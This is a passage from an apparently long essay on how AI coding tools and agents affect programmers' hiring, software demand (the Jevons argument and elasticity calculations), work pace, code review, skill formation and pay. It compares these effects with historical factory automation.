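Employers can cut hiring because they expect AI tools to save labour, even when the tools save little. Dismissing people is expensive, so a manager who expects to need fewer programmers in two years may leave vacancies unfilled now. Crane and Soto, like Raymond and Dillon, note that their results could partly reflect such anticipation. In that case, hiring could recover if the tools save less labour than employers expected. It could also recover if cheaper software creates enough new work.

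### The first evidence on coding agents

Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before most firms had coding agents. Anthropic began selling a version of its agent Claude Code to large organizations that August, and Cursor, a rival, followed in October. Raymond and Dillon's estimates therefore describe the effects of coding assistants, not agents.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied AI coding assistants and agents at 718 firms, using 300 million records of programmers' work. Both made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to firms' software output or employment. Code review limited the gains from agents. Reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and more of the proposed changes needed revision. As long as people have to approve the code, a firm can't reduce its staff in proportion to the time it saves on writing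 it.

The payroll data for exposed occupations do not yet show a change in trend after coding agents arrived. The gap for young workers grew to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or between 5 and 6 points a year. It then grew slightly more slowly, by 4 points in the next 11 months. These figures combine programmers with many workers who do not use coding agents, so they could hide a faster decline among young developers.

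Raymond and Dillon suggest that AI agents could extend the losses to more senior engineers. The Stanford dashboard shows modest declines among developers in their late twenties and early thirties, which could be the start of this or a delayed effect of the earlier fall in hiring. When firms hire fewer beginners, the next age group shrinks a few years later, because a developer who was 24 in 2023 was 27 in 2026. To tell the two explanations apart, economists would have to follow individual developers and see whether more of them are losing their jobs.

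## Whether cheaper code creates enough new work for programmers

If AI makes software much cheaper, people will want more of it, and the additional work could make up for the labour that AI saves. Optimists often call this the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he pointed out that Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given task, yet Britain burned more coal because steam power had become worth using for many more tasks. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects something similar in professional work. In his view, each piece of work will need less labour, but customers will order so much more work that total employment will grow.

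Angelo also gives the counterexample of accounting software, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. The growth went to a smaller number of highly qualified accountants. Programming also differs from coal because a software firm can meet additional demand with coding agents instead of programmers, whereas a steam engine could not do more work without burning more fuel.

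### Why deciding and delivering may still need people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) make the strongest case that programmers will do much of the additional work. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides software development into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means working out what users, the business and regulators need. Executing means designing the program and writing the code. Delivering means testing the result, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has already taken over most of the executing, but that this matters less than people think because earlier studies found that developers spent only 9% to 61% of their time coding.

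They expect people to keep the other two parts however good AI becomes. Once AI can make a decision reliably, every competitor can use it, so firms can gain an advantage only from harder decisions that still need human judgement. Societies can also use law and professional norms to hold people responsible for what software does.

The argument from responsibility is sound, but it does not show how many people a firm needs. If agents do most of the testing, one engineer may be able to take responsibility for work that used to require five.

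Narayanan and Kapoor also describe demand for software as highly price elastic. They argue that farming lost most of its jobs because people can eat only so much, whereas nearly all office work could use more software and a modern car already runs on about 100 million lines of code. These examples make it plausible that demand is far from its limit, but they do not measure how much demand responds to price.

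### How strongly demand has to respond

In Bessen's basic model, an industry gains jobs whenever the price elasticity of demand is above 1. For programming jobs to grow, the elasticity for software must be higher, because programmers' pay is only part of software's price.

Suppose a program costs $100, of which $50 pays for programmers. AI then halves the programmers' labour in each program and costs nothing to use, so the price falls to $75. Each program now needs half as many programmers, so sales must double to keep them all employed, even though the price has fallen by only a quarter. If the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price, it has to be ln 2 ÷ ln(100/75), or about 2.4.

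More generally, let s be programmers' share of the price, f the fraction of their labour that AI saves, and k the cost of the AI as a fraction of the wages it saves. The new price, as a fraction of the old one, is 1 − s × f × (1 − k), and the break-even elasticity is:

ε = ln[1/(1 − f)] ÷ ln[1/(1 − s × f × (1 − k))]

The table gives the break-even elasticity when AI saves half the labour.

| Programmers' share of the price | AI is free | AI costs 20% of the wages saved | AI costs 50% of the wages saved |
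|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 10.7 |

A demand elasticity just above 1 is enough to prevent job losses only if programmers' pay makes up the whole price and the AI is free. In the $100 example, the number of jobs would fall by about 8% even with the elasticity of 2.13 estimated for American cotton cloth in 1810.

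More powerful AI makes the condition harder to meet. If it saved 90% of the labour in the $100 program, the price would fall to $55 and sales would have to grow tenfold to save the jobs, which requires an elasticity of about 3.9. As AI saves more of the labour, the required increase in sales grows without limit, but the price can't fall below the $50 of other costs.

If AI also halved the other $50, which pays for things like sales staff and management, an elasticity of 1 would be enough. Better or entirely new products can also raise sales without a price cut.

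If people remain essential to most of the work, as the argument about deciding and delivering implies, AI threatens fewer jobs but also can't make software cheap enough to set off a huge increase in demand. Suppose coding takes a third of programmers' time and AI does all of it for free. The labour in each program falls from $50 to about $33, and the price falls by only 17%. To keep the same number of programmers employed, sales still have to rise by 50%, which requires an elasticity of 2.2.

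### What is known about demand for software

Economists have no reliable estimate of how much demand for software rises when its price falls. The closest substitute is a comparison in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) between the growth of American software output and the growth of output per developer. Output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.3% a year, and has grown faster since ChatGPT's release. Because total output grew faster than output per developer, the number of developers kept rising, by more than 400,000 since 2022 to a record 2.5 million in February 2026.

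Output therefore grew about twice as fast as output per developer. This would imply an elasticity of about 2 if prices had fallen in proportion to the labour saved and nothing else had increased demand. But smartphones, cheaper computing and economic growth also increased demand, so the response to price alone was probably weaker. Bessen's count covers only developers, while employment in coding occupations as a whole has grown by about 1% a year since ChatGPT's release. He expects demand to keep creating jobs in the near future, but warns that it could be satisfied, as demand for cloth was.

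Buyers may also hold back. Beck, a veteran programmer, points out that a firm has a reason to wait if it expects code to be cheaper next year, although it may start now because experiments are cheap.

Greater use of software does not always bring in money to pay programmers. A mill needs more labour to make more cloth, but a software company needs almost none to supply another copy of a program. Programmers gain work when somebody pays for new programs or new features. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, give the example of Tailwind, a free tool for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising as AI agents used it on people's behalf. But fewer people visited its website, where such projects usually find paying customers, and its creator reported that revenue had fallen by close to 80%.

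New companies could be another source of demand. Angelo reports that Americans are starting more businesses each week than ever before, according to the Census Bureau. But that figure covers every kind of business, and a founder who uses coding agents may never hire a programmer.

### Far more code but only slightly more finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much additional software AI tools produce. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much activity had increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents work alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work alone.

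| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a shared project) | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
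| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

Developers may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so timing can explain only a small part of the 180% increase in commits. The effect on releases is less certain. Interactive use of Claude Code raised releases by 29%, but the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive agents were close to zero.

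Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing it for users. They estimate from the autocomplete results that more code is a very poor substitute for this work. By their estimate, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most about 59%.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study as evidence that people remain essential to deciding and delivering. But it also contains evidence against their view that better AI will not change this. Agents increased commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, apparently because they also do some of the later work. As agents take on more of that later work, the human work in a finished program could keep falling.

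Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New Android apps recovered only modestly after a long decline.

Total use did not rise with the number of new products. Each month's new Apple apps together received about as many ratings in their first three months as earlier months' apps had, and downloads of new Android apps were also flat. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing an earlier decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may have no time to find and try them.

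These results cast doubt on the idea that consumers will pay for much more programming. They are weaker evidence about business software, because the study leaves out programs that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor see more room for growth there, since apps compete for people's limited time, while a company can keep finding procedures to automate.

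### Who does the additional work

Even when cheaper code leads someone to order new software, the project may need very few people. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude model translated the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and other copies reviewed every line. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, spent most of the time monitoring the results and correcting the process.

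Sumner estimates that without AI, the job would have taken a small team a year, during which Bun would have had no bug fixes or new features. That was unrealistic, so the plan had been to keep the old language and impose stricter coding rules. The rewrite was therefore a new project that AI made worthwhile, as the Jevons argument predicts, rather than a year's work taken from a team. But it provided less than two weeks' work for one engineer. It may also reduce future work, because it was meant to prevent a type of bug that engineers had been fixing one at a time.

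Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because it had two things most software projects lack at the start: an old program that defined what the new one had to do, and a set of tests with a million checks that could show whether the new one worked.

Microsoft hopes to do the same on a much larger scale. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, software-engineering researcher Van Deursen quotes a job advertisement that sets a target of one million lines of code per engineer per month. At that rate, Microsoft could rewrite the billion lines it wants to replace with about 83 engineers in a year. Van Deursen considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize even several million lines in months. If these doubts are justified, such projects will employ more people than the target implies, but companies will also commission fewer projects.

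Customers may do some of the additional work themselves. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software but fewer developers, partly because restaurant owners, coaches and teachers are now building programs they would never have hired anyone to write. He also argues that companies lack good ideas, not developers. This contradicts Huang's claim that companies have a long backlog of ideas, and neither offers data that would settle the disagreement.

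Businesses are also starting to build tools they would once have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had passed up one or more software purchases because coding agents let it build what it needed. The survey did not measure how much money was involved. In a separate survey of developers, only 18.6% of those who built software for their own organization said it replaced a paid product. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their team.

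This shift could create programming jobs as well as eliminate them. Suppose ten programmers at a software company make a product for 1,000 customers. If each customer instead had a programmer work one week a year on its own version, the customers would together need about 20 full-time programmers. If their office staff built the tools with AI agents, the customers might not need any programmers.

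National figures show no large shift so far by American businesses from buying software to writing their own. Between 2022 and 2025, packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6% of their software investment, while software written in-house fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so these figures would not reflect an increase in what the same staff produce, but they should reflect a large shift of programming jobs from software companies to their customers. Software publishers have also not needed more staff to supply the growing market. They employed 652,900 people in August 2026, slightly fewer than in November 2022.

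A program also has to keep working after somebody builds it. The creators of the Craft suite used AI agents to start 12 free alternatives to products such as Photoshop and Microsoft Word, and produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. In their own plans, they rate the typical application as only 50% ready for real work. A business that relied on one would need somebody to test, secure and repair it.

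For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lawyers or accountants will replace software engineers by building their own tools. They expect people to spend more total time getting computers to do new things, in work that combines software skills with knowledge of a particular field. But they leave open whether today's software engineers will fill those roles.

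## How AI tools change programmers' daily work, skills and pay

Most experienced programmers have kept their jobs since AI tools arrived, but they spend their days differently. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports two surveys of the same 88 developers. In the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code than before they got an AI assistant, and 2% said they spent more. Of the six activities in the survey, only reviewing code took more time on average.

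Coding agents take over still more of the writing of code. In a mid-2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, nine in ten developers used agents at least once a week (cited in Srinivasa Desikan, 2026, *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*). Stack Overflow's surveys give a lower figure of 59% in April 2026, up from 31% in 2025 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

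### Supervising an agent

A programmer using an agent has to judge the finished code and also answer the agent's questions and its requests for permission to run a command or open a file. Running a command can delete data, and opening a file can reveal a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even careful developers therefore check the machine less closely than economists and engineers usually assume.

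How much freedom developers gave their agents varied much more by person than by task. Programmers evidently still have some choice over how they work, which assembly-line workers did not have. When survey respondents were asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses mentioned firm limits on agents or ways for people to observe or undo their actions. The sample came from social media and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

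### The comparison with Amazon's warehouses

Some employers leave programmers less choice. In May 2025 Noam Scheiber of The New York Times interviewed Amazon engineers who compared the change in their jobs to earlier changes in the company's warehouses. Picciano (2025) reprints the story in *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!*. Three engineers said managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. One said features that used to take a few weeks were now often due in a few days, which left less time for feedback and alternative ideas. Another's team was about half as large as it had been a year earlier, but managers expected roughly as much code from it. Using AI was officially optional, but the engineers said they could hardly meet their goals without it, and the goals affected their performance reviews.

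Amazon's warehouse workers once walked miles a day to find goods. In newer warehouses, robots bring the shelves to them, and each worker picks hundreds of items an hour instead of dozens. Amazon has hired hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers since the robots arrived, so the engineers who compare their work to warehouse work are describing its pace and content rather than the number of jobs. Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, said that programmers used to have slack because nobody could monitor a complicated project lasting a month or two. Employers can now monitor the work and expect it sooner.

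According to the story's subheading, which Haldar quotes in *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, other developers welcome the shift. One Amazon engineer called the newest tools "scarily good". But the two named programmers who defend AI, Simon Willison and Harper Reed, do not work for Amazon. Willison considers AI a gift to people who build prototypes, although he also says that reviewing code is never the fun part of the job. Reed thinks programmers no longer need to understand their code as deeply, just as car workers no longer measure every angle by hand.

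Amazon replied that it regularly checks whether teams have enough staff, and that it sees AI as a way to augment engineers' expertise rather than replace them. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written that AI saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years of tedious work upgrading old software.

Three anonymous accounts are too few to show how common these conditions are, even at Amazon, and one of the engineers reported only modest gains from AI. Haldar sees the story as a return of Frederick Taylor's two principles, measuring all work and separating thinking from doing. The engineers' complaints fit the principle of measurement better, because engineers still do much of the thinking even though AI has taken over much of the doing. However, AI now also drafts the memos in which they propose solutions.

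### A company that set out to double its output

More complete evidence comes from a software company that ordered a similar speedup and gave researchers its records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A merged pull request is a proposed change that has been made part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

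| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Days with coding activity per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside working hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

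The company reached its target in the tenth month. The typical pull request grew, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

AI's share of the gain is less certain. Output per developer hardly changed when the company announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when each developer began using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The researchers estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, including people with no recorded AI use, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it didn't limit spending on AI and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12%, which could be due to chance.

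Code review did not keep up with output. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. In a separate survey of 239 code reviewers, reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

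The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But developers only reverse a change if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo it, so this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals per developer still rose by about 40%, because developers were making so many more changes. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

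### Learning with and without AI

Programmers who check AI's work need to recognize mistakes, a skill they have traditionally learned by making and correcting their own. In a randomized trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) tested whether AI interferes with this learning. They recruited 52 programmers who worked in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

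1. Everyone completed a short warm-up task without AI.
2. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for explanations or for complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI.
3. Everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts, could read the code and could find errors in it.

In Anthropic's summary, quiz scores averaged 50% with AI and 67% without it. In the paper itself, the gap is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

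AI did not clearly save time either. The AI group averaged about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

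| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

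People who used AI to understand the code did about as well as people without AI. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more capable, so the table does not prove that asking questions protects learning.

The trial also measured a narrow kind of learning. Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), points out that it concerns material new to a programmer rather than general programming ability. InfoQ also cites a study that concluded that using AI might not hinder students and could help them. Shen and Tamkin's participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, which they had been told to finish as fast as possible for a flat fee. People who know they will need a library for years might take more trouble to learn it, although a programmer with an Amazon-style deadline might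 not.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less thought from the user. They did not test this. Fan (2026) stresses in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across a whole population. Companies record people's output with AI but not their ability to work without it.

### How beginners become senior engineers

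Beginners also learn from the small jobs that senior colleagues give them. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six experienced engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea. The experienced engineers said AI now does much of the routine coding, debugging and documentation that they would once have passed to a junior.

One start-up founder let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month. Yet he had learned his trade as a part-time developer, writing code to order and debugging it every day. He said nobody had solved the serious problem of who would become the next senior engineer.

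His choice makes sense for his own company. A firm that pays to train a beginner may lose them to a competitor once they become useful, so each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere. AI makes this problem worse by reducing the value of the work beginners do while they learn.

The students described a similar loss at university. One had received the same grade in two related courses. He felt he had learned the subject in one, but in the other had mainly become better at using ChatGPT. He had first tried to do his assignments alone, but gave up because the other students were using AI and getting nearly perfect marks.

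An engineer at a large company disagreed with the other five. He said juniors there did and learned much the same things as before, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at large firms may protect beginners. Another engineer's team had designed such a programme. Newcomers start with a change as small as adding a missing full stop, and take it through review and release themselves. Later they choose a problem and work out how to solve it.

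The study drew on only fourteen people from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common any of this is. The younger group had not yet started their careers, so the evidence about lost tasks comes only from senior engineers. If those engineers are right, the fall in junior hiring will eventually leave firms short of experienced staff, and the juniors they hire may take longer to become useful.

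### Pay, hours and exhaustion

Base pay has changed little in response to AI so far. In ADP payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it grew at similar rates in more and less AI-exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, inflation-adjusted pay grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure.

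These figures cover many occupations and leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income. If a company kept an engineer's salary at $150,000 but cut an annual share award from $80,000 to $40,000, the data would show no change. Employers are also slow to change salaries. Two opposing effects may also cancel out. Pay may rise when AI takes over a job's simple tasks, because the remaining work needs more expertise, and fall when AI takes over the expert tasks.

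Programmers may not keep the time that AI saves. Someone who finishes a day's work by lunchtime could go home, or the employer could double the day's work. The programmer Steve Yegge calls the second outcome the "AI vampire", according to Srinivasa Desikan. A target of twice the output gives the saved time to the employer, and the company that set one also saw slightly more work in the evenings and at weekends.

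Even people who set their own hours describe the new work as tiring. Willison, who has 25 years' experience, can run four agents on four problems at once, but is worn out by about 11 in the morning. Ioannou (2026), a technology executive, writes in *AI Promised Less Work. I Have Never Worked More* that he used to handle two or three serious tasks a week, one at a time. He now switches among several agents, each of which occasionally needs his attention. These accounts can fit with the survey in which most developers reported a lighter workload, since each task may take less effort while the number of tasks grows. Bilić Arar (2026), in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists*, attributes engineers' burnout less to workload than to the change from building software to reviewing it.

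### Whose work is becoming more skilled

The case that AI improves the job is strongest for senior engineers, who hand routine coding to agents and spend more time deciding what to build and judging whether the result is sound. Some managers also benefit. At the company that doubled its output, adopting AI raised managers' pull requests by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for most engineers, apparently because managers who had written little code could now contribute more.

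Deskilling better describes some junior jobs. Srinivasa Desikan quotes an engineer at a large San Francisco company who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because he passed his manager's instructions on to the AI. Someone else plans his work and the AI carries it out, which resembles the division of labour that Braverman described. Srinivasa Desikan expects similar pressure on programmers in cities such as Bangalore, whose jobs depend on foreign demand for cheap code, but gives no figures for how their work has changed.

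The Amazon engineers fit neither description well. They still need their skills but have less time to use them, so their main loss is control over the pace of work. Reviewers who approve twice as many changes without comment are in a similar position.

A job can also require more judgement while the people doing it lose the knowledge that judgement depends on. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the gap between a program and its team's understanding of it. She describes a student team that, seven or eight weeks into a project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something or explain its own design decisions. Today's senior engineers learned to judge code by writing it for years without AI, so their success with agents is weak evidence that people who start with agents will acquire the same judgement.

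## Where programming resembles the factory cases and where it does not

No single factory case matches what has happened to programmers since 2022. Firms have changed their hiring much as German manufacturers did when they installed robots. Economists disagree about the causes, much as they do about the American factory decline. Demand for software is still growing, as demand for cotton cloth was in the 19th century.

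| Case | Demand for the product | Number of jobs | Job quality | Who lost | What protected workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton weaving | Grew at home and abroad | Cotton jobs nearly tripled, 1788–1862 | Hand weavers' pay collapsed; mills set the pace | Hand weavers | Almost nothing |
| American steel and cars | Grew fast, then slowed | Rose for decades, then fell | Good pay without a degree | Carriage makers, later steelworkers | Rising demand, while it lasted |
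| Computerized machine tools | No direct measure | Fewer production jobs | Depended on who could edit programs | Production workers with less schooling | Possibly unions |
| New York typesetting | Several papers closed | Fell as printers left | Pay kept, skills lost | Entrants | Lifetime job guarantees |
| Robots, United States | Grew too little to save jobs | About 3.3 lost per robot | Lower wages | Factory workers and local businesses | Little |
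| Robots, Germany | Strong exports | Fewer in factories, little change overall | Better jobs for many who stayed; lower earnings for machine operators | Mainly entrants to factories | Works councils, broad training |
| Dutch firms that automated | No direct measure | Slower growth afterwards | Little clear change in daily pay | Incumbents, especially older ones | Benefits replaced 15% of lost pay |
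| American factories after 2000 | Imports took part of the market | Down 5.8 million in ten years | New jobs paid less | Displaced workers, young people without degrees | Retraining aid, for trade-related losses only |
| Programming before AI | Grew enormously | Grew, but stalled in the 2000s | Developers' pay and status rose | Probably some routine programmers | Scarce skills |
| Programming since 2022 | Still growing | Coding jobs up about 1% a year | Less coding, more reviewing | Beginners | Experience |

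### Fewer openings, disputed causes and uneven gains

Raymond and Dillon compare the firms that adopted GitHub Copilot to the German manufacturers, and contrast both with the Dutch firms, where existing workers lost income. The similarity holds so far, but the German study spans twenty years and the Dutch losses grew over five years. The main Copilot estimates describe firms only a year after their contract review, which is too soon to detect losses that build up slowly.

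Over longer periods, American workers already in their jobs have usually not escaped losses from new technology. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studies how new technologies have affected occupations since the 19th century. By following each age group as it grew older, it finds that employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly or fell among people already at work. The decline was only partly due to young people avoiding those occupations. In the paper's simplest comparison, older groups fared worst.

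AI's effect on programming jobs is as hard to isolate as automation's effect on factory jobs was. Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring at the firms studied, depending on the assumptions. Nobody has a reliable figure for automation's share of factory job losses. Economists studying programmers have one advantage, because GitHub's records show which firms bought Copilot, whereas nobody had counted the robots in each American town.

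Companies' own explanations make it harder to tell how much AI contributes to layoffs. When the payments firm Block announced that it was laying off about 40% of its staff in a restructuring around AI, its shares rose about 20%, according to *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a study by Digital Planet at Tufts University. Rewards like this encourage companies to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls "AI-washing".

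In both programming and manufacturing, buyers and owners can gain while a minority of workers lose. Cotton cloth became far cheaper as weavers' pay collapsed, and shareholders across the United States received some of the profits from robots. Block's investors gained in the same way. Owners of software companies are less certain to gain, because AI can also help customers do without those companies. Digital Planet reports that software companies lost about $285 billion in market value after the release of Claude-based tools that automate office work. Unlike hand weavers, programmers who receive shares as part of their pay have a stake in these gains and losses.

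### Programmers can afford a job loss better than most workers

High pay makes an occupation worth automating, as the weavers' golden age did for weaving. But it also lets people build up savings.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They combined four measures with equal weight:

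- savings that workers could spend quickly, after subtracting debts such as credit-card balances;
- how closely their skills match those that other occupations need, especially growing ones;
- how densely jobs are packed in the places where they live;
- the share of them who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

Web developers and software testers both score 97, which means the average worker in each occupation is better placed than 97% of American workers. General office clerks score 22 and secretaries 14, although AI could affect a broadly similar share of their work. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores.

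Workers whom the statistics classify as "computer programmers", rather than developers, score only moderately among the exposed occupations. Manning and Aguirre suggest that specialized skills or older age explain such scores. The "computer programmers" category had already lost about three-quarters of its jobs by 2022.

Education may not reduce the loss. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced graduates lost 20% of their pay and people who had not finished high school lost 3%, and another in which more educated workers lost less. But a developer on the 2022 median salary of $127,300 would still earn about $102,000 after a 20% cut, while a former machine operator who lost the same percentage could have trouble paying the rent.

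These scores describe people who already have the jobs. A graduate looking for a first programming job may have a student loan and no savings. The people with a financial cushion are therefore mostly experienced developers, who have lost the least so far.

### Programmers have little collective bargaining power

Few American programmers belong to a union, whereas about 45% of metalworkers did in the early 1970s. Programmers also lack the two advantages that made New York's printers so strong. The printers' union controlled who could learn the trade, but anyone with a computer can learn to program, and employers can also hire abroad. The printers' second advantage was that a strike could make a newspaper permanently lose a day's sales. A software company can keep selling its existing software during a strike, although it would soon need somebody to fix failures and security holes.

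Programmers have instead relied on being scarce. If a manager set unreasonable deadlines, they could leave for another employer, as about a quarter did each year in the 1960s. This works only when other firms are hiring. Amazon's engineers reported higher output goals while technical hiring was down at large firms generally.

Experienced engineers still have some leverage, because firms need them to review what AI writes. The printers won their guarantee at a similar stage, when publishers could nearly do without them but still needed their consent. A union of programmers might make a similar bargain and protect its members by reducing recruitment further. Beginners would have no more say in that bargain than New York's school-leavers had in the printers' deal of 1974.

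### Software jobs are in richer places than factory jobs were

Factory closures did the most damage in towns that depended on a few plants. Software jobs cluster too, but mainly in large cities and university towns. Digital Planet projects that Silicon Valley will lose a larger share of its jobs to AI over the next two to five years than any other major metropolitan area. It also puts Boulder, Madison, Ann Arbor and Durham-Chapel Hill among the 25 cities at greatest risk.

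The projection covers only displacement and leaves out any jobs that AI creates. It is also very uncertain, with a national total of 9.3 million jobs and a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how quickly firms adopt AI.

Losing a job usually does less harm in a big city. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence from firm closures that displaced workers, especially graduates, find new work more easily in larger labour markets. They also calculate the share of workers in each area whose occupations are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope with it. This share is 2.9% in San Jose, 3.1% in Seattle and 3.4% in San Francisco, against an average of 3.9%. It is highest in places such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerks.

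A city's size offers less protection if its main industry shrinks, as Detroit's history shows. A programmer in San Jose has many possible employers, but most of them could stop hiring at the same time. Local businesses would then lose customers. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) warns in its headline of an AI shock to the "urban coffee shop".

AI's effects could be less geographically concentrated than programming jobs are, because AI could affect office work almost everywhere. Brookings puts average exposure to generative AI at 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones.

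### AI affects a different kind of worker

Liu and colleagues compared technologies across nearly two centuries by matching the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They counted a task as exposed when new patents described something very similar to it. Throughout the 20th century, technology shifted demand towards occupations that required more education, paid better and employed more women.

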